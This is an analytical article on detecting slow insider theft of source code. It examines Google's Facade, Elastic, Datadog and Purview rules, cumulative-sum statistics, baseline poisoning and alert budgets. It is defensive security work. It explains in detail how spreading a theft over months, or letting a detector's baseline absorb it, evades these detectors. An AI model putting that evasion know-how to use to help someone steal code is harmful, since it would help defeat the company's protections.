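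person's score = sum, over all clusters, of the highest event score in the cluster.

Suppose one employee opens 40 pricing documents with scores between 0.6 and 0.8. They all fall into one cluster, and the total is 0.8. Another employee opens a pricing document, a chip schedule, an unpublished research paper and a report on a security flaw, with scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. These form four clusters, and the total is 2.8. Facade ranks the second employee far higher because it looks for people exploring several places where they have no apparent reason to be.

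That choice makes sense for catching someone who is searching the company for secrets, but it is odd for catching someone who already knows which secret they want.

### Fifteen volunteers

To test Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks simulating insider attacks. Most were software engineers, and all had shown an interest in security. They used their existing access to look for sensitive information outside their normal area of work. They could target plans for the next hardware product, AI research, security research or the inner workings of a media-sharing platform, but nobody told them which specific resources to look for. They were not allowed to take anything out of the company.

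Investigators used the volunteers' reports to find 980 events that clearly belonged to the attacks. Of these, 686 were internal web or service requests, 258 involved documents and 36 involved database tables. The rest of the company worked as usual, so Facade had to pick out the attacks from real activity. Its training data covered one year and ended 90 days before the exercise.

Kantchelian and colleagues first imagined analysts reviewing single events, starting with the highest score. The daily numbers in the table are based on 10 billion events a year, roughly the number left after Google removes repeats.

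| Share of events examined | Events a day | Attack events found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000,000 (0.0003%) | About 80 | The highest-ranked one |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 270 | Four, all aimed at the hardware product |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 2,700 | Almost 10% of the hardware events, and at least one event for three of the four targets |

The paper's best-known figure, 0.0003%, is the share of all events that analysts would have to examine before they reached the first of the 980 attack events. Recall at that point is about 0.1%. The figure is easy to misread as the share of employees Facade wrongly suspects, or as its error rate when it finds most attacks.

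Low recall for events is less damaging than it sounds because one event can be enough to start an investigation that uncovers the others, and many of the 980 events were harmless in themselves, such as looking up a colleague in the company directory. Still, Kantchelian and colleagues conclude that reviewing single events alone would be too expensive for Google. The volume is high, and consecutive events on the list are usually unrelated, so analysts have to start from scratch each time.

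Ranking people worked better. Each day, simulated analysts examined the ten people with the highest scores, skipping anyone they had examined in the previous week. They found three or four of the fifteen attackers, depending on the training run. Ten people a day is less than 0.01% of a workforce of over 100,000, which is the paper's other headline figure. Ranking people by the sum, average or maximum of their scores would have required orders of magnitude more audits for similar results.

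Ten audits a day for two weeks comes to 140. Auditing 140 people picked at random from 100,000 would find an average of 0.02 of the fifteen attackers, so finding three or four is a very good result, though eleven or twelve went undetected. With so few attackers, the true detection rate for insiders like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 50%. The attackers were also allowed to work together, which makes the sample even less informative.

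The test also favored Facade in two ways. The volunteers had instructions to look outside their normal work, which is the kind of access that Facade scores highly. Kantchelian and colleagues also assumed that analysts would recognize any attacker they examined, but a Google investigator spoke to Linwei Ding in December 2023 and closed the case.

### An old model and contaminated training data

Kantchelian and colleagues tested whether the model goes out of date quickly as companies reorganize and start or cancel projects. They trained further versions on data that ended immediately before the exercise, 180 days before it and a year before it. At the low false positive rates that matter in practice, the year-old model did about as well as the newest one.

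This is probably because the model learns how groups of colleagues relate to groups of users and receives a fresh description of everyone each day, so it does not have to remember what each person does. A company could therefore train it on a period that ended before a suspected theft began, with little loss of accuracy. As discussed in the previous section, that is much harder with a baseline built from each person's own past.

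Training data may already contain an undiscovered theft. To measure the harm, Kantchelian and colleagues copied the volunteers' attack events into the training data and labeled them as normal. With one to four copies, analysts could still find an attack event by examining 1 event in 100,000. With up to 16 copies, they had to examine 1 in 10,000. At 256 copies or more, the model did worse than random guessing.

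This is fairly reassuring for a company of Google's size. An insider who reads 1,200 files in a year adds about as many bad examples to the 10 billion ordinary ones as one copy of the 980 attack events would.

A smaller company has less ordinary activity to dilute reads of stolen files. If 2,000 engineers each read 600 files a month, a year of data contains 14.4 million reads, and 1,200 stolen files are about 0.008% of them. The 256 copies of 980 events that broke Google's model were only about 0.0025% of its data. The comparison is rough, because repeating the same events is different from adding 1,200 separate files. Nobody seems to have tested Facade at this smaller scale, so Google's result may not carry over.

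### A year of slow reading

Neither the volunteers' attacks nor these variations included an insider who collected material over months. The exercise also didn't test Facade on repository files. Volunteers with the AI research target sought source code and model weights as well as documents, but Facade scored only their use of documents, database tables and internal services.

Facade needs a person, a resource and a time for each access. A per-file repository log has all three, but deciding what to count as a resource is harder than adding the log. If the company treats its single shared repository as one resource, every engineer uses it, so accessing it doesn't distinguish one engineer from another. If it treats each file as a resource, a file may lose its history when someone moves it to another directory, and Facade ignores the first access to any resource without a history. Kantchelian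 and colleagues found that Facade works less well on internal web requests than on documents, and suspect that poorly chosen identifiers are part of the reason.

Google's version also ignores resources that more than 2,000 people use in a day. This excludes things such as company-wide announcements, but in a repository it could also exclude a valuable library that thousands of engineers' tools read. The limit depends on actual use, so a confidential document that 160,000 people are allowed to open but few do would still be included.

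Suppose the company solves these problems and uses Facade's method on the payments engineer, who opens five new pricing files each working day. Each file's description consists mostly of pricing developers. She has few colleagues in common with them, so each first read gets a high score, say 0.8, and this is as true in December as it was in January. (Reading the same file repeatedly would lower its score, because she would become one of its regular users, but she needs each file only once.)

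The weekly total then discards most of this evidence. All the pricing files have similar readers, so they probably form a single cluster.

| | Colleague who traces a bug for one day | Insider, first week | Insider, 48th week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing files opened that week | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Score from pricing files | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pricing files read so far | 5 of 1,200 | 25 of 1,200 | 1,200 of 1,200 |

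After a year, she has read the whole pricing engine, but her score is the same as a colleague's who spent one afternoon on a bug. The clustering counts 25 similar files as one, and the seven-day window leaves out what she read in earlier weeks. Both choices were sensible for the attacks Google had in mind, but they hide how much she has read and how long she has kept reading, which distinguish her from the colleague.

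She gives the detector many chances, but the weeks are far from independent because she gets much the same score every time. If 0.8 is too low to put her on the list of people whom analysts examine in January, it will usually be too low in June. So if her chance of making the list is 2% in any one week, the probability that analysts reach her within 48 weeks could still be close to 2%. If the weeks were independent, it would be 1 − 0.98^48, or about 62%. In the exercise, she would also have been competing for a place on the list with volunteers who were looking in several places at once.

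The filter for common events can hide some of her reading too. If a teammate is tracing a rounding error in the pricing engine that week, her reads and the teammate's look like shared work. Requiring more than one such colleague would reduce this, because a small team seldom has three people working on unrelated bugs in the same code, but it would also let more false alerts through.

If the engineer takes her own team's code instead, every read gets a low score, and changing the clustering or the window won't help. Kantchelian and colleagues call this Facade's main limitation, and Google relies on other defenses against such thefts. Much of what Ding took may have been his own team's code. Coding agents with their own accounts have no coworkers, so Facade would need to describe them in a different way.

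### One access outside the job

One property of Facade makes it suited to catching slow theft. It scores each event by who the person is and who else uses the resource, regardless of how much that person read in the same week or year. An employee who opens one confidential chip schedule every three months would never exceed a limit on volume, but each of the four accesses in a year could still score as high as if they had all happened in one afternoon.

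This is most useful for small, valuable items with a narrow group of regular users, such as unreleased designs. It is less useful for something like the pricing engine, where many people from other teams with legitimate reasons for access would also get high scores.

Google finds it too expensive to review single events, partly because of its size. The company with 2,000 engineers would log about 39,000 file reads a day. Examining 3 in a million would produce one alert every eight or nine days, and examining 1 in 10,000 would produce about four a day, which a small security team could handle. It is unknown whether those alerts would include real thefts as often as Google's did, because a smaller company has less data to learn from and its engineers may work across more of the code.

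## Adding up small excesses over months

Facade's total covers only seven days, and many commercial rules for source code detect bursts of clones within minutes. To catch gradual accumulation, a detector has to add up excesses that are too small to notice in any one month. This works only if the total excess grows faster than the ordinary variation around it.

### Rules that look for bursts

Elastic's *GitHub Exfiltration via High Number of Repository Clones by User* (2025) is a rule for the company's log analysis software. The April 2026 version runs every eight minutes, looks back nine minutes and raises an alert if one user has made at least 25 clones in that window. It counts clones rather than distinct repositories, so 25 clones of the same repository would also trigger it.

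In the typical case described in the rule's guide, a script uses a stolen access token to clone one repository after another. All three of its references concern Shai-Hulud, an attack on the software supply chain. Such scripts are worth detecting, but they behave very differently from an insider who collects code slowly. An engineer who cloned one more repository every month would need two years to reach 25, and the rule would never count more than one at a time.

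The monitoring company Datadog has two similar rules. *GitHub mass exfiltration via cloning of repositories using a personal access token* covers unusually many distinct repositories cloned within a short time. *GitHub anomalous number of repositories cloned by user* covers an anomalous number of clones, and Datadog warns that new staff will probably cause a spike. Obey and Massey (2021), in *Detect security threats with anomaly detection rules*, explain that Datadog's anomaly rules learn a baseline from each user's or machine's past behavior. If an engineer clones a little too much every month, those clones become part of her baseline.

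Elastic's *First Occurrence of GitHub User Interaction with Private Repo* (2023) comes closer to what a company needs. It flags a user's interaction with a private repository they have not touched in the last 14 days, so it could flag the payments engineer's first visit to the pricing repository. But she returns every working day, so she would trigger it only once, while a colleague who visited once a month would trigger it every time. Elastic gives the rule low severity and treats it as a building block for other detections. The rule doesn't count how many different repositories trigger it for each engineer over a year, but a company could do so as a crude measure of accumulation.

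### Purview's 30-day total

Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management, a product for detecting data leaks and theft by employees, includes a feature called cumulative exfiltration detection. It totals what a user has moved out of the company in the last 30 days, across channels such as email, cloud storage and portable drives. The user's risk score rises if the total is unusually high for the organization or the user's peer group. Microsoft's *Create and manage insider risk management policies* lists departing employees who take data slowly over a range of days as an example of what the feature can reveal.

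Purview uses three kinds of peer group.

| Peer group | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Shared sites | People who use similar sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service |
| Organization | People close to the user in the reporting hierarchy |
| Job title | People with similar titles who are also fairly close in the hierarchy |

The peer groups help with people whose jobs involve sending files. Microsoft gives the example of a salesperson who emails customers far more than the average employee does but no more than the rest of the sales team.

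The main difficulty with source code is that Purview measures files leaving the company, not code being read. If the payments engineer saved 1,200 pricing files on her laptop over a year, her total would stay at zero until she moved them out. It could then rise sharply, since Purview's device monitoring covers every file type except .exe and .dll files. An alert then would still be valuable, but the company would have lost a year of chances to notice the collecting. If she instead moved out 100 files every month, the 30-day total would stay at about 100 while the true total climbed to 1,200.

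Purview also starts scoring a user only after a triggering event, such as a termination date in the personnel system or a serious alert from another policy. According to Microsoft, it can then look back 90 days for most signals and 10 days for Exchange Online email. A policy triggered by Linwei Ding's resignation would therefore have missed his main uploads, which had ended almost eight months earlier.

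In August 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that Purview would no longer score activity that it had already included in a cumulative exfiltration alert. This reduces repeated alerts about the same files, but an analyst's mistake can now remove evidence from later totals. Suppose an employee sends out 60 files, an analyst wrongly accepts the explanation, and the employee sends out 30 more the following week. The next score counts 30 files instead of 90. A company using the feature should keep its own running total that includes files analysts have already cleared.

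### How evidence grows

In a 30-day total, an insider's extra files have to stand out from a month of ordinary variation. A longer total includes more of those files but also more variation, so it isn't obvious how much a company gains by waiting.

Suppose an innocent engineer's monthly new-file count has a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far it usually strays from its average. An insider adds δ new files every month. After *n* months, the extra files come to *n*δ. The ordinary variation adds up more slowly, because busy months partly cancel quiet ones. If the months are independent, the standard deviation of the total is σ√*n*, and the strength of the evidence is

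signal = *n*δ / (σ√*n*) = δ√*n* / σ.

If the company raises an alert when the signal exceeds *k*, the insider's extra files must total *k*σ√*n* to reach that level. Smaller totals usually go unnoticed.

If σ is 200 files and *k* is 3, the total over 12 months is 3 × 200 × √12, or about 2,080 files. If the detector counts only files outside an engineer's usual area, ordinary variation should be much smaller. With a σ of 20, the total falls to about 208.

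| Months in the total | Extra files at the alert level, all new files (σ = 200) | Extra files at the alert level, out-of-area files only (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 60 |
| 3 | 1,040 | 104 |
| 6 | 1,470 | 147 |
| 12 | 2,080 | 208 |
| 24 | 2,940 | 294 |

Insiders who take these totals would reach the limit only on average. If the variation follows a bell curve, a detector would flag only about half of the insiders who took 2,080 files in a year, because chance would leave the other half below the limit. For the detector to flag 90% of insiders, each would have to take about 2,970 files.

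The payments engineer's 100 extra files a month give a signal of 0.5 in a single month and 1.7 when added up over a year, which is still well short of 3. At that rate she would reach 3 after 36 months, but the pricing engine has only 1,200 files, so she would have accessed them all after 12.

Stealing a fixed number of files more slowly makes the theft harder to spot, even with an ideal detector, because each extra month adds ordinary variation but no more stolen files. The signal from taking all 1,200 files over *n* months is 1,200 / (σ√*n*), which is 6 if the theft takes one month and 1.7 if it takes twelve. Adding up the monthly excesses recovers only some of the evidence lost by spreading the theft out.

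The same arithmetic applies to clone counts. If the number of repositories an engineer newly clones each month has a standard deviation of two, one extra repository a month also produces a signal of 1.7 after a year.

### Better relevance or a longer window

The detector would normally catch the payments engineer much sooner if it counted only out-of-area files. With a σ of 20, the 100 files she takes in the first month give a signal of 5, so she would normally stand out that month rather than after three years.

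The smallest monthly excess that reaches the alert level is *k*σ/√*n*. Reducing σ to a tenth therefore lowers that excess as much as making the window 100 times longer. A detector that counted all new files would need a century of records to match one year of the out-of-area count. Companies need more than a week of history, but after that they may gain more from a better relevance score than from another year of logs.

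This depends on the score counting the stolen files. If it treated half of the pricing files as part of her normal work, her signal would still be good, at 2.5 in the first month and 3.5 after two. If she took her own team's code, almost none of it would count, and the smaller σ would not help. The directory-based score would also have to use a history from before she began collecting, so that the pricing files still count as distant.

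Both values of σ are assumptions. In a company where engineers often trace bugs across team boundaries, out-of-area reading might vary by 100 files a month instead of 20, and most of the advantage would disappear. The payments engineer's signal would then take nine months to reach 3. A company can measure the variation in its own logs before deciding whether to spend money on storage or better scoring.

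### The cumulative sum test

A fixed window works best if it starts when the theft does, but the company doesn't know when that is. If the company adds up the last 12 months and an insider began stealing three months ago, the total includes nine months of variation unrelated to the theft.

The cumulative sum test reduces this problem. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 in *Continuous Inspection Schemes*, as a way to notice when a factory's output had changed. It adds up the excess each month but subtracts a small allowance, and it never lets the running sum fall below zero. If *x*(*t*) is the new-file count in month *t*, then

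*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − mean − allowance).

The company raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen level. Because *S* can't fall below zero, quiet months years ago can't offset a theft that starts now.

Suppose the mean is 300 new files a month, the allowance is 100 and the alarm threshold is 1,000. An insider who reads 200 extra files a month reads 500 in total, so the sum grows by 500 − 300 − 100 = 100 each month. It reaches 1,000 after ten months, when she has collected 2,000 extra files.

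The table compares her with an innocent colleague who has two busy months on a new project.

| Month | Colleague's new files | Colleague's sum | Insider's new files | Insider's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 500 | 200 |
| 3 | 650 | 550 | 500 | 300 |
| 4 | 250 | 400 | 500 | 400 |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| 6 | 300 | 100 | 500 | 600 |

In month 3, the colleague looks more suspicious. By month 6, the colleague's sum is nearly back to zero because the project is over, while the insider's keeps growing. The test can therefore tolerate a burst that would exceed a monthly limit of 600 files, while still responding to a persistent excess that stays below that limit.

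Real counts vary, so these sums would be less tidy. If σ is again 200 and the months are independent, the average delay for this insider is 10.3 months by a standard approximation, close to the simple answer. An innocent engineer would set off the alarm about once in 940 months, which comes to about two false alarms a month among 2,000 engineers.

The payments engineer takes 100 extra files a month, exactly the allowance, so her sum doesn't tend to grow. It could still reach 1,000 by chance, but that would take 38 months on average. There is about a 15% chance of it happening within the year she needs.

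Reducing the allowance to 50 would shorten her average delay to 17 months, which is still too long, and increase false alarms among 2,000 engineers from about two a month to 14. Counting out-of-area files works much better. With a σ of 20, the company could divide the allowance and the alarm level by ten, to 10 and 100, and keep the same rate of false alarms. The payments engineer's sum would then grow by 90 a month and normally pass the alarm level in the first or second month.

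### A baseline that absorbs the theft

These calculations assume that the mean stays at 300, but many systems update the baseline continually because people's work changes. If the system uses the average of the past six months, an insider who takes 200 extra files a month gradually raises that average. In her seventh month, every month in the window includes the extra files, so her measured excess is zero.

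Researchers have studied this problem mainly in network security, where an attacker may deliberately feed a detector misleading data. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a detector that learned normal traffic in a large network from recent data. With clean training data, the detector missed 4% of simulated attacks that flooded the network. When the attacker had added an average of 10% more traffic to the affected links during the previous week, it missed 24%. When the added traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, it missed about half. Each week's training data included some of the increase, so the next increase looked smaller than it was.

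Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly this can happen for a very simple detector. It takes the average of its training data as the center of normal behavior and flags anything farther from the center than a set radius. They assumed an attacker who knows the detector and adds the most damaging data it will accept. If the detector starts with *n* data points and the attacker adds *i* more, the center can move by

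- *i* / *n* radii if the detector keeps only a window of *n* points;
- at most ln(1 + *i* / *n*) radii if it keeps everything.

The attacker has to supply 3*n* points to move the center by three radii in the first case, and about 19*n* in the second. A detector with a long memory is much harder to mislead because every new point makes up a smaller share of its data. But Kloft and Laskov note that a detector that remembers everything is also slow to adjust to legitimate changes.

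They then tried the attack on a detector trained on 250 real web requests, using 20 kinds of malicious request. The attacker had to replace at most 35% of the training data before the detector accepted the request. Other detectors may resist the attack better. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, found that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were relatively robust against this kind of contamination.

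None of these experiments used logs of engineers reading code, so their percentages don't apply here, though the mechanism probably does. An insider can benefit from it without understanding it, just by collecting code at a steady pace while the software updates its baseline of her normal work.

The next table shows the cumulative sum test for the insider who takes 200 extra files a month. The allowance and alarm level are the same as before, and only the source of the mean changes. The middle column assumes the company has three years of earlier records.

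| Month | Sum with the past six months as baseline | Sum with the whole history as baseline | Sum with a fixed earlier baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 284 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 | 524 | 600 |
| 10 | 0 | 787 | 1,000 (alarm) |
| 12 | 0 | 896 | Already flagged |

With the six-month baseline, the sum peaks at 200 and then falls back to zero, although she is still taking 200 files a month. With her whole history as the baseline, the alarm comes in month 15 instead of month 10. A company that chooses the wrong mean could therefore lose most of the benefit of a test designed for slow changes.

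### Fixed references, lifetime totals and peers

The most direct defense is to freeze a reference period. The company might compare every month of 2027 with the engineer's access in 2025, so that nothing she does in 2027 can change the baseline. Kloft and Laskov's model includes a related safeguard: if the detector starts to flag too much innocent activity, it reloads a saved safe state and temporarily stops updating. This would be less useful for the payments engineer, because her ordinary work would still fit her shifted baseline and cause no rise in false alarms. However, the saved state could serve as the frozen reference.

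A frozen reference goes out of date when an engineer changes teams or starts using a coding agent. The company then has to set a new one, but it should also keep the old one. If an engineer began collecting code before the reference period, the reference already includes the theft, and her excess will look like zero as long as she continues at the same pace.

Lifetime totals, such as the share of the pricing engine's files an engineer has ever opened, avoid the problem because they don't depend on a recent average. But these totals also grow with time for engineers doing ordinary work. An engineer who opens 20 random pricing files a month while tracing bugs would have seen about 18% of the engine's files after one year and 64% after five. So a company should compare people with similar lengths of service, or look at how fast their totals rose, rather than apply one limit to everybody.

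Peer comparison limits how much one person can move the baseline. Kloft and Laskov show that if an attacker supplies a share ν of the training data, the baseline's center can move on average by no more than ν / (1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. This version of their result assumes that the detector accepts all the innocent data. An engineer in a team of nine who supplied a ninth of the data could move the center by at most an eighth of a radius on average. If the baseline were built only from her own activity, she would supply all the data, so there would be no limit. The company can reduce her influence further by leaving each person out of the peer average used to judge them.

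Peers bring a different problem to a cumulative test, because some people always read more than their colleagues. An engineer who normally reads 550 new files a month in a team that averages 300 would add 150 to the sum every month and set off the alarm in the seventh. It makes more sense to compare changes:

excess = (her count now − her reference count) − (peers' average now − peers' reference average).

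If an engineer's count rises from 300 to 600 while her peers' average rises from 300 to 400, her excess is 200. The formula removes the effects of her long-standing habits and of projects the whole team shares. It would need testing on real repository logs, and it still misses an insider who was already collecting during her reference period.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a more technical defense for the kind of network detector they had earlier misled. For repository access, the simpler measures seem a better place to start, because the company knows who made each read and can easily keep old totals.

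### Projects and unusual months

The square-root relation assumes that one month's variation is independent of the next month's, which is rarely true of engineers' work. Someone who joins a new project in March will probably read more code than usual in April too, and perhaps until the project ends in September.

If neighboring months have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further month, the variation in a 12-month total is about 63% larger than the simple formula gives. The alert level then rises from 2,080 files to about 3,400. If the company keeps the old level, it will get more false alarms. In the extreme case, a project adds the same number of files every month for the whole year, so the innocent excess grows as fast as an insider's would and a longer window does not separate them. To tell the two apart, the company can compare the engineer with others on the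 project, or check whether the extra files are related to the project.

Regular cycles cause a similar problem. If everyone reads more code before a release in June, a reference period from January will produce several high sums at once. Comparing June with the previous June helps if releases come at the same time each year, and comparing engineers with their peers may help if they don't.

Access counts like those in the logs from Gates and colleagues also have heavy tails: extreme months are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Suppose an engineer reads 300 new files in each of 11 months and 5,000 in the twelfth because she has taken on a large migration. That one month raises her standard deviation to about 1,300. If the company used this figure in the formula, her yearly alert level would be about 13,500 files, more than eleven times the size of the pricing engine.

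The migration would also add 4,600 to her cumulative sum and set off the alarm immediately. One remedy is to cap how much any month can add. With a cap of 300, the sum needs at least four high months to reach 1,000, so a single unusual month can't trigger the alarm by itself. The cap also keeps a sudden theft from triggering the alarm in its first month, but a burst rule can cover that case. The company should also estimate σ with a measure that is less affected by extreme months, such as the range that contains the middle half of the monthly counts.

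### When a few files hold most of the value

Even with perfect statistics, a count treats all files alike. The out-of-area count reaches its yearly alert level at about 208 files, but those could be test data or the most valuable part of the pricing engine. Peter Williams's theft of eight exploits shows how valuable a very small theft can be.

Suppose that most of the pricing engine's value lies in 12 files that contain its formulas, and that an insider from another team opens a different one each month. After a year she has read every formula, but with a σ of 20, her signal is only 1 × √12 / 20, or about 0.17. If she kept opening one file a month, it would still be below 1 after 20 years.

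A company can give valuable files more weight, but someone has to choose the weights, and innocent colleagues' visits to those files will also count for more. For a set this small, tracking coverage of the 12 files separately would be simpler.

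## Setting the number of alerts and testing the detector

A company that scores engineers' access has to choose the score at which someone investigates. A lower threshold catches more thefts but puts many innocent people under investigation. The right threshold depends heavily on how rare theft is, which a detector's recall and false positive rate do not measure.

### Why most alerts are wrong

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, uses the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also about 10,000 who are healthy, so someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The fallacy is to overlook how rare the disease is (its base rate) and assume that the chance is close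 to 99%.

The same arithmetic applies to insiders. If *b* is the share of people who are stealing, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then the share of alerts that are correct is

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose one of 2,000 engineers is stealing code, and the detector has the 80% recall and 2.5% false positive rate that Gates and colleagues reached in one of their tests. The table also shows a company with 100,000 employees.

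| | 2,000 engineers, 1 thief | 100,000 employees, 1 thief | 100,000 employees, 50 thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent people flagged per period | About 50 | About 2,500 | About 2,500 |
| Thieves flagged, on average | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 0.03% | 1.6% |

If the larger company has proportionally more thieves, its precision is the same, but its investigators have 50 times as much work.

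The number of innocent people who get alerts also grows over time. If the detector runs monthly and its false alerts fall on people at random, about 26% of innocent engineers get at least one alert in a year. In practice, the same people would probably get alerts repeatedly because their jobs are unusual.

Improving recall does little for precision. Axelsson imagines a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of alerts are correct. Lowering recall to 70% reduces that only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher finds that the problem persists and that the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

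### Working backward from an alert budget

A company can base the number of alerts on how many people its investigators have time to examine. If they can examine five a month, a company with 2,000 engineers needs a false positive rate of about 0.25%, a tenth of the rate in the example. It can set the alert threshold without any examples of theft by running the detector on several past months and picking the score that about five engineers exceed in a typical month.

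Estimating how much the stricter level reduces recall requires examples of theft, real or simulated. For a rough idea, suppose the scores of thieves and innocent engineers follow bell curves of equal width. A recall of 80% at a false positive rate of 2.5% then means stealing raises a person's score by an average of 2.8 standard deviations.

| Innocent engineers flagged a month | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
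|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 20 | 1% | 68% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 31% | 24% |

Cutting the alerts by 90% therefore lowers recall by 30 percentage points. A company with 100,000 employees and the same five alerts a month would have a recall of 14%. Real access counts have heavier tails than a bell curve, so the actual loss of recall could well be larger.

Slow theft produces a weaker signal. The payments engineer's 100 extra files a month raise her yearly new-file count by 1.7 standard deviations. If the company examined the engineers with the five highest yearly counts, it would catch about 14% of thefts like hers. If it counted only files outside each engineer's usual area, and ordinary variation were as small as the 20 files a month assumed earlier, it would catch about 99% in the first month. To catch 99% with the yearly new-file count, it would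 have to flag roughly 70% of its innocent engineers, so adding investigators can't make up for the weak signal.

The budget also depends on how investigators react to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but cites research on power stations and other plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. Even at the strictest level in the table, about three in four alerts are false. It seems sensible to tell investigators in advance that most alerts will have innocent explanations, and to treat an alert as a reason to look at a few records, not as an accusation.

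### Ranking people instead of using a fixed level

A fixed score threshold makes the workload uneven, since five engineers might exceed it in a quiet month and 60 in the month before a release. Ranking avoids this because investigators examine only the five highest scores each month. Google used ranking to test Facade.

But a ranked list is full even when nobody is stealing, and it can leave out an engineer with a suspicious score in a month when many others score higher. A company could keep the ranking and also investigate every score above a very high fixed threshold.

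The same people also tend to stay at the top of the list. Kantchelian and colleagues found that skipping anyone examined in the past week helped Facade catch more attackers at every budget they tried. For gradual accumulation, a week is probably too short, because a build engineer with an innocent explanation would soon be back on the list. Leaving people out for a year would give an insider who had misled an investigator time to finish collecting the code. The company could instead return people to the list only when their totals have grown. If investigators clear the payments engineer after she has read 20% of the pricing engine, she might return to the list at 40%.

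Even when a detector ranks activity well, the highest-ranked activity is still mostly innocent. Senator and colleagues tested their detectors on the computer activity of about 5,500 people, with simulated insiders added. Malicious activity was 65 times as common among the 50 highest-ranked user-days (one person's activity on one day) as in the data overall. But only about 0.08% of all user-days were malicious, so about two or three of those 50 were malicious.

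### Adding other signals

An access alert means more if the same engineer has just resigned or sent an unusual amount of data out of the company. Suppose that half of thieves resign around the time of their alert, while 1% of innocent engineers resign in any month. If resigning is otherwise unrelated to unusual reading, the evidence multiplies:

odds of theft = (1 / 1,999) × (80% / 2.5%) × (50% / 1%) ≈ 0.8.

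Odds of 0.8 correspond to a probability of 44%, compared with 1.6% for the access alert alone. The company would flag an innocent engineer about once every two months.

The signals are unlikely to be fully independent. Engineers who are leaving may read widely to write handover notes. If 10% of them trigger the access alert instead of 2.5%, the probability falls to 17%. Data transfers have the same problem, because someone who sets up a new laptop may clone many repositories and transfer a lot of data on the same day.

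Requiring both signals also halves recall, from 80% to 40%. That rule would work poorly in a case like Linwei Ding's, in which most of the uploads came long before the resignation. The company can instead use the second signal to decide whom to examine first, and still examine the engineers with the highest access scores even if they lack a second signal.

Combining several detectors can help too. Young, Memory and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, found that the best detector changed from month to month. Without knowing in advance which would be best, their combined detector came within 5% of the best one in six of eight months and within 10% in the other two. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random malicious user-day above a random ordinary one, and the combination scored between 72% and 90%. Even at 90%, a tenth of ordinary user-days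 rank above a malicious one on average. If 5,500 people work 20 days a month, investigators would have to look through about 11,000 ordinary user-days before reaching it.

The company can also wait after an alert to see whether the access continues. Acting on every alert is expensive when intruders are rare, and ignoring alerts makes the detector useless, so *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting suits gradual accumulation fairly well. If the payments engineer triggers an alert at 20% of the pricing engine, the company could check again a month later. A colleague who triggered the same alert while tracing a bug would probably have stopped by then, whereas she would have read another 100 files. The delay is harder to justify if those files could be the most valuable ones.

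### A test for slow collection

A company has to test its detector on its own logs, with thefts whose timing it knows, because none of these calculations can measure how well that detector works.

Young and colleagues' method is a good starting point for testing the detector. A separate team wrote 13 insider scenarios based on documented cases, picked real users whose activity suited each role, and added simulated actions to those users' real records. That team did not know the detectors in depth, and the people building the detectors did not see the scenarios in advance. Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014) describe a similar method in *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*. They write scripts for the insiders and choose real users to fill the roles. They can reuse a script with different users or in a different period to create a new test case.

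Young and colleagues limited all 27 of their simulated cases to one month, citing a finding that two-thirds of known insider cases develop in less than a month. That limit excludes the other third and any slow cases that nobody discovered.

A company with two or more years of per-file logs could test longer campaigns as follows:

1. Use the first year as history, and set the alert level from it before adding any thefts.
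2. Choose targets that a competitor would want, with help from the people who maintain the code.
3. With written approval, add simulated reads to a copy of the logs, spread over 3, 6 or 12 months. For the 1,200 pricing files, that means 400, 200 or 100 a month. Some campaigns should be steady and others should come in batches, as Ding's uploads did.
4. Run each campaign both outside the person's own area and inside it.
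5. Replay the logs in order, so that the detector sees only the past and updates its baseline as it would in real use.

The fifth step matters because the simulated reads have to enter the insider's history. If the company added them only to the final month, the test would not show whether the baseline absorbs the theft. The company should also avoid simulating several thieves in one team at once, since they would make each other's reading look normal.

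Long campaigns give a detector many chances to flag an insider by accident. At a false positive rate of 2.5% a month, a detector whose alarms were unrelated to the theft might still flag 26% of the insiders during a 12-month campaign. The company should therefore replay each engineer's logs with and without the theft, and count only the alarms that the theft causes.

Recall is not enough to compare detectors. The table shows two invented detectors that each catch 80% of 12-month campaigns.

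| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Time to alarm, when there is one | 3 months | 10 months |
| Share of the subsystem collected by then | 25% | 83% |
| Average share collected, counting missed thefts as 100% | 40% | 87% |

Detector B mostly alerts the company to code it has already lost. The last row includes the missed thefts because otherwise a detector that caught only the easiest cases would look fast.

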